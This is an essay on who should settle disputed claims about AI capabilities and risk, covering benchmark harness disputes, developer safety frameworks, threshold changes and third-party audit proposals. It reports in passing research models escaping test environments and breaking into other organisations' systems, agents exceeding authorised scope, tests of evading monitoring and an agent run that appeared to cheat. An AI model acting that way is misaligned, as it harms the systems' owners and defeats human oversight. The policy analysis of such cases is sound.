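# Who should adjudicate contested claims about AI capabilities and risks

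## What is disputed about AI systems, and what adjudicating it involves

Developers, the companies that build and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, make claims about what those systems can do and how safe they are, and other people often have grounds for doubting them. To adjudicate such a claim is to settle it for some practical purpose, by a procedure that others should accept. Customers use the outcome to choose products, companies use it to decide whether to release a model, and legislators have begun to attach legal consequences to test results. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Claims About AI* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies how risky a model is using its performance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Adjudication is difficult because the developer usually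 holds the best evidence and also gains most from a favourable reading of it.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched the model GPT-6 Astra. The same day the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks, published two results for it on the ARC-AGI-3 test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% under one arrangement and 99.9% under another.

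ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, makes the score depend on the number of moves. If the median successful human player finishes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 therefore earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

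Astra's two scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that delivers the task, determines which tools the model can use and controls what it retains between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a shorter one (compaction). These features mattered more than reasoning effort. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard one. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort.

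The dispute over harnesses had begun five weeks earlier, in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the official harness, on which the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's engineers found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

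ARC Prize used a plain set-up because, in its own earlier trials, a specially engineered harness had lifted Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a score partly measures the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness. In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said general settings that every customer can use were fair, so long as testers report the settings and the cost. By Astra's launch, ARC Prize had decided to publish results from both harnesses, with a label on each.

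OpenAI used the higher figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote explains that the company changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". At a briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* noted that the company did not officially call Astra AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect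 score would not prove AGI.

Neither side disputed the two numbers. ARC Prize had run both tests itself, on unpublished games, and it released the costs, replays and testing code. OpenAI cited the independent 99.9% result to the press. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, the *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several other figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes false statements, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations carry a few points of noise and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. An embargoed draft had also put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for Astra at maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower effort setting, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result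 with a better one. OpenAI does disclose on its page that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

### Matching the claim to the test

If both parties accept the numbers, the dispute must be about what the numbers support. In a policy brief published by Stanford University, Salaudeen and colleagues propose examining this by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The answer to the first question depends on whether the claim is about a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), or a construct, an abstract quality such as intelligence that a tester can only infer.

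One worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model is good at specialised science in general, since the test leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to the claim that the model reasons at graduate level, because nobody has shown that success on GPQA carries over to reasoning outside science.

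Comparing claims with what was tested also sorts out the Astra case fairly well. One claim is that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features switched on, plays unfamiliar grid games at least as efficiently as ordinary people. ARC Prize tested exactly this claim and found that Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

A bolder claim is that Astra is a leap over its predecessor, Sol. This is true, but OpenAI's table supports it with the wrong evidence. The table compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the comparison and admitted that the outlet had printed it too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain. The July argument that Sol was ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, had a similar flaw. It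 relied on the public games, which ARC Prize keeps off its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for them.

For AGI, the match fails at the first question. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI once defined it as a system that performs all economically valuable work at least as well as people do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). A set of grid games covers neither definition. Other evidence was also mixed. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, Astra scored 61.2 in OpenAI's own table, hardly above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which seems right given what anyone had tested by then.

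Which harness gives the true score depends on what the score is for. A firm that will use Astra through OpenAI's own interface has good reason to look at the 99.9%, while someone who wants to rank models from several companies on equal terms needs the 62.7%.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do. It includes the choice of harness, the wording of instructions, the tools on offer and sometimes extra training. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites the unpredictable effect of such enhancements as one reason the science of capability evaluation remains underdeveloped. The effect can be large. According to TNW, a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or poor elicitation. The mistake matters little with a puzzle game, but a tester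 who elicits poorly when checking for a dangerous ability will report the model as safer than it is. Some evaluators respond by reporting a range of results, as METR did when it gave three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Capability, risk and acceptability

The argument over ARC-AGI-3 was only about capability claims, which concern what a system can do under stated conditions. Risk claims concern how likely a system is to cause a harm and how bad that harm would be. Acceptability claims concern whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. The launch of Astra involved all three kinds of claim, most visibly in cybersecurity.

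The capability claim was that Astra, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI backed it with benchmarks and expert-led assessments in which the model broke into hardened web browsers. The finding had consequences because Astra had reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

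Whether the sale of Astra will lead to more or worse break-ins is a question about risk. The answer depends not only on the model but also on who gets access, whether the safeguards hold, and whether defenders use the same abilities to repair flaws before attackers reach them. There is less evidence on such questions. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 policy article in *Science*, lists AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence, along with biological attacks, large effects on employment and loss of control over AI systems. Experts make very different predictions about these risks.

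OpenAI then made an acceptability judgement. It released a version that refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and kept the strongest abilities for selected partners.

People easily mistake a dispute over one of these claims for a dispute over another. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where Sol, without production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. Suppose two engineers accept both findings but disagree about the risk. One thinks the loss of monitoring makes an undetected accident more likely, and the other thinks the better behaviour outweighs that loss. A third engineer may share the second's estimate and still oppose the release, because the people who would suffer from an accident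 have not agreed to bear that risk. An outsider would think all three were arguing about whether Astra is safe, and would naturally call for more tests. Those tests might help resolve the first two engineers' disagreement but would do little to address the third's objection.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a factual question as a matter of whose side one is on. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and a sceptic could suspect that its training data included those flaws. To address this concern, OpenAI built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop does not measure how much prior exposure had helped. Still, better testing can narrow this disagreement, whatever one thinks of OpenAI.

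Thresholds blur the distinction further. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a question of capability, but whoever set the threshold had to judge how much capability is too much to release without extra protection. A critic who says a model "should have counted as Critical" may be disputing the test results or where the threshold was set, and should specify which.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

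Most of what outsiders know about a new model's tests comes from its system card, the document in which the developer reports them, usually at release. The developer chooses what goes into it. Anka Reuel, a co-author of the Stanford brief, and her colleague Mike Hardy checked Astra's system card for the basis of the hallucination figure that had changed on launch day. They told Forlini that they found "barely any details about the evaluation" and that the card didn't even include the number of test items. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the card whether 2% or 4.2% was the better estimate.

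ARC-AGI-3 was an unusually easy case because ARC Prize owned the test and could run the model. For many of the claims that matter most, outsiders neither own the test nor have access to the model. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026) that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, because evaluations of unreleased models and experiments in containing them remain largely inaccessible outside the companies. He cites the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each revealed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, and observes that nobody else could have reproduced or verified what happened. A victim may notice a break-in, but it cannot see the instructions the model was following or how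 often the same model had tried something similar inside the company.

Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* contrasts those incidents with another event from the same period, in which an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results. Unlike most claims about AI, these results came with proofs that any competent mathematician could check without OpenAI's help.

Only the developer can see a model's training records, too. ARC Prize came to believe that leading models had trained heavily on puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's private numbering of colours in its written reasoning, although the testers had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. Google could have checked its records, but ARC Prize had to infer the answer from the model's output. Even in the Astra tests,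 the people running them could not see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserved from move to move.

Official review does not automatically correct the imbalance for the public. OpenAI submitted Astra to the United States government before release, under a voluntary agreement whose details neither side has published. Forlini reports that Brockman declined to elaborate when reporters asked how the process worked.

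### The jobs within adjudication

Deciding a contested claim about an AI system involves several separate jobs. In the Astra dispute, several parties ended up sharing these jobs without anyone having planned it.

| Job | What it involves | Who did it in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Choosing what to ask and which conditions count | ARC Prize, with OpenAI pressing for other conditions |
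| Obtaining evidence | Getting access to the model, the records and the staff | ARC Prize, without sight of the model's hidden reasoning |
| Testing | Running the trials and recording the results | OpenAI in July, ARC Prize in September |
| Weighing | Judging how far the results support the claim | ARC Prize, OpenAI's president and the press, each separately |
| Deciding what follows | Turning a finding into a release, a purchase or a rule | OpenAI and its customers |
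| Hearing challenges | Receiving objections and correcting mistakes | ARC Prize, which now reports a second harness |

One body can do several of these jobs, and there are reasons both to combine them and to separate them. Whoever frames the question strongly influences the answer, as the two harnesses show, so a tester that simply accepts the developer's framing is less independent than it looks. But a body that frames questions and never runs tests may ask for things nobody can measure.

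Trust also depends on how a body does its job. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, and its published testing policy is meant to limit the conflict of interest. The policy lists the donors, requires staff with a stake in a company to withdraw from decisions about that company's models, and has three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods, though not each result. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders notice and question apparent departures from them. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in ARC Prize's own table cost more than $17,000. If this is a breach, it looks harmless.

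Five candidates have serious advocates. Developers know their systems best and can test them earliest, with the fullest access. Outside evaluators, who test a system or a company's safety practices without working for that company, can offer a judgement that does not depend on the product's success, and OpenAI's 2026 pilot gave some of them a closer view. Public authorities, such as regulators, government testers and courts, can compel a company to hand over evidence and can enforce a decision. A separate fact-finding body would establish the facts and leave all recommendations to others. Members of the public would have to live with the risks, so their advocates argue that a group of citizens who have studied the evidence should help judge which risks are worth taking.

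## The case for letting developers judge their own models

Developers already judge most contested claims about their own models, because most of the testing happens inside their companies. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that this was still true in November 2026, although technology companies had by then also called for independent assessment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic argues that a developer should always be the only judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. The case for developers is therefore that they are the best judges available now, and that outsiders should add to their work rather than replace it.

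### What developers can do that others cannot

A developer has records that outsiders never see and versions of its model that never refuse a request, and it can correct weaknesses during training. Some experiments also need its infrastructure. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff tried to retrain it to a dangerous level of capability in biology or hacking to see whether a malicious user could do so. They asked outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such work. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the assessors' comments and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

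This advantage applies more to understanding the model than to understanding the harm it could cause. OpenAI had to invite specialists to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5, and it concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. An engineer may know a model thoroughly and still not know which step in making a pathogen most people fail at.

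Developers can also act fast. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before. Anthropic gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, which is a long time if the danger is a model still in training. But speed matters most for provisional steps, such as pausing a training run. OpenAI did not confirm its finding about Astra until 1 September, so the settled judgement took 25 days, nearly as long as Anthropic gives its reviewers.

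Another argument for letting developers judge their own models is the need for secrecy. A report that shows exactly how testers got a model to help with a weapon would also help anyone trying to build one. OpenAI therefore makes assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and approves their publications in advance. This risk is a good reason to limit what assessors publish, but not to exclude them, and OpenAI has given some of them models with the safety measures removed.

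Finally, developers bear the blame when their models cause harm, and it seems fair that whoever answers for a decision should make it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outside evaluator that wrongly cleared a model would be unlikely to face anything comparable. But blame comes after the harm. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A lawsuit cannot reverse those deaths, and few companies could pay for that much damage.

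### From threshold to system card

Developers try to earn trust in their judgements by publishing the procedure behind them. OpenAI published its procedure in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was rewriting by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI first sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat is Critical. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for Critical models, its rule is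 to "halt further development".

Staff then run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best harness they have, and they treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers the preset scores but is not bound by them. The committee can rule that the model has crossed the threshold, rule that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or a test by outside experts.

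If the model has crossed the capability threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could come about and how well each safeguard works. The same committee judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it can only make a recommendation. OpenAI's executives make the decision, a board committee oversees them, and the company publishes a summary of the results and its reasoning, usually in the system card. The procedure formally separates the capability claim from the risk claim, but one committee assesses both, and the executives who decide whether the risk is acceptable also run the business. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that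 a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The version of Anthropic's procedure that took effect on 8 July 2026 centres on a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the decision when the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

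Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This may be the most useful check in either procedure, because these readers know enough to notice an omission. About once a year, an outside firm examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether it reached the right conclusions.

### The commitment to pause

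Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

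Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are as good. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause.

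Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for self-judgement. The old rule required Anthropic to assess its own model, which it knows better than anyone, but the new rule adds its competitors' models and safeguards, which it can assess only as an outsider. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

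The change also reduced the value of earlier assurances. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He still thought it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later.

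### When OpenAI ruled against itself

OpenAI has not always found in its own favour when judging its own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a Critical rating for Astra, which came with burdensome precautions. After the Hugging Face break-in and the early findings on Astra, the company paused some training, including work on Astra and its successors. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.

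Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised during internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, and said it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

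The Critical rating is weaker evidence than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra two days after announcing it, though with the strongest abilities restricted. A high rating for hacking can also attract customers. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the achievements that OpenAI publicised with it, including finding 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more persuasive because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's break-ins, and another runaway model would have done it serious harm.

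More importantly, outsiders see only the rulings that OpenAI announces. Suppose its advisory group had considered twenty borderline questions and resolved two against the company. The public might hear about those two and never learn that the other eighteen had been close. Such announcements refute the claim that OpenAI never rules against itself, but they don't show how often it gives itself the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is less than overwhelming.

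A record of the close calls would help, and OpenAI's framework already requires the company to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, but outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI publishes about major releases. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credited OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI had defined both the scale and its "Critical" threshold and had also done the assessing.

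### An operating system nobody could inspect

Some developers' claims do not go through a safety procedure. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the announcement in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and could not establish what the agents had achieved.

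The single prompt was "many thousands of lines" long, and Google did not report how many attempts it took to write. Google said the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but did not define either term. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so the team added countermeasures and started again. Students often build simple operating systems, and many examples are public, but Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied one.

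Google could have answered much of this by releasing the prompt, the code and the logs of what the agents did at each step, but it released none of them. The details of a toy operating system are hardly dangerous to publish, though Google may have had commercial reasons to withhold them. Rabanser and colleagues credit the company for reporting the exact cost, $916.92, and accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for long periods with little or no help. But they could not judge how much of the result came from the model and how much from the people who had prepared the task.

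### Who moves the threshold

The written frameworks are meant to make self-judgement more accountable than a press release would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI, tested this by scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect impossible standards. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

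Independent checking was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees in its framework that outsiders will repeat its tests to see whether they get the same results. OpenAI promises outside evaluation if it decides that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must seek external review when a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The reviewers comment on the company's report, but the policy doesn't require them to rerun the tests.

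Critics also object that a company can rewrite the thresholds it must meet. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, which Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed remedies across society. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor.

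Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration. But a model that crosses it is also classed as "highly capable", which triggers the compulsory external review and the promises to delay, so a narrower definition postpones all of these.

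The companies reply that early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature to fix precise safety margins, and that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Some revisions have been stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes a log of them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, so its rewrite was not a surprise, although the company was still working on it two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

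This reply shows that thresholds must be open to revision, but not that the company whose model is approaching a threshold should make the final decision on moving it. A change log lets outsiders see the change but gives them no power to stop it. Companies could address much of the objection by judging each model against the thresholds in force when its training began and applying new ones only to later models.

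### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls over their systems, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The Associated Press called the accord an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

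The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break its promise to the president without breaking the law. Companies' own frameworks can carry more legal weight. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

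The accord has still had some effect. In November OpenAI cited it when announcing that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step and noted that it was voluntary. He also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and that the new agreements provided less. OpenAI had chosen the four organisations itself and agreed the terms of access with each.

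## The case for outside evaluators and auditors

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the danger that AI would speed up AI research itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, reviewed that part of the report and said in May that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. METR's earlier research had found that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Few members of the public could have made this criticism, and a company has little reason to publish it about itself.

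Outside evaluators with technical skill and no stake in the result can test claims that the public cannot test and that the developer should not settle alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because much of the evidence is rightly confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Companies already show their private accounts to financial auditors, who publish an opinion that investors can use.

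A developer's managers may press safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule, and people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. An evaluator who works with several companies can also notice a weakness they all share, which even an honest developer cannot do because it does not see its rivals' systems. Anthropic would need this kind of comparison between companies to apply its own promises to delay.

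Developers accept much of the argument. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as critical to the safety ecosystem. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise. But the Forum recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which in practice lets the company decide when to have one.

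### Testing, auditing and working inside the company

Outside evaluators test what a model does under set conditions, usually through an API, the channel that customers' software uses to reach the model. Most evaluators have no better access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues, and only a few see a model early or read its private reasoning. Such a test can show that a model can write a working attack on a web browser, but not whether the company's own staff use the model without safeguards.

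An audit examines the company as well as the model. The auditor checks the company's statements against the evidence and its conduct against a standard. For example, the auditor might read the records of a release decision or repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results fairly.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually at the company's offices. They can examine systems while staff are using them and question the people who run them. The categories overlap, since an embedded evaluator may carry out an audit and an auditor may test models. Still, when a company announces an "independent evaluation," it could mean anything from a week of API access to a year in its offices.

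### The proposal to audit whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that make the most capable AI systems. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal concentrates on harms that follow directly from what a company does or fails to do, so it excludes slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people come to rely on AI.

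Auditors would examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected while the company's researchers use a stronger version with fewer restrictions. A software update may also give the chatbot new tools the following week, or thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly guarded server. Records of computing use help because unexplained use may point to a model that nobody has mentioned to the auditor.

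The more an auditor has to take on trust, the less readers can rely on the audit, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors should catch | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
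| 2: Moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
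| 4: Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for every frontier developer and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January, they thought Level 1 was already achievable and Level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither government would trust the other's companies.

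Audits that are practical now would not reliably expose a company that set out to deceive its auditor. This is a serious weakness, since distrust of the company is one reason to want an audit. But carelessness and wishful thinking may also cause many failures, and a Level 2 audit could catch much of both.

Under the proposal, private auditors, commercial or nonprofit, would conduct most audits, partly because governments struggle to recruit specialists and partly to keep any one institution from controlling all AI oversight. Public authorities would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

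### Rules on shares, payment and disclosure

Under the proposal, a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company under audit, but other team members may if they disclose them. Brundage and colleagues make this exception because many experts on frontier AI hold such shares, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Similarly, someone who had recently left an AI company could answer a narrow technical question for an audit but not lead it.

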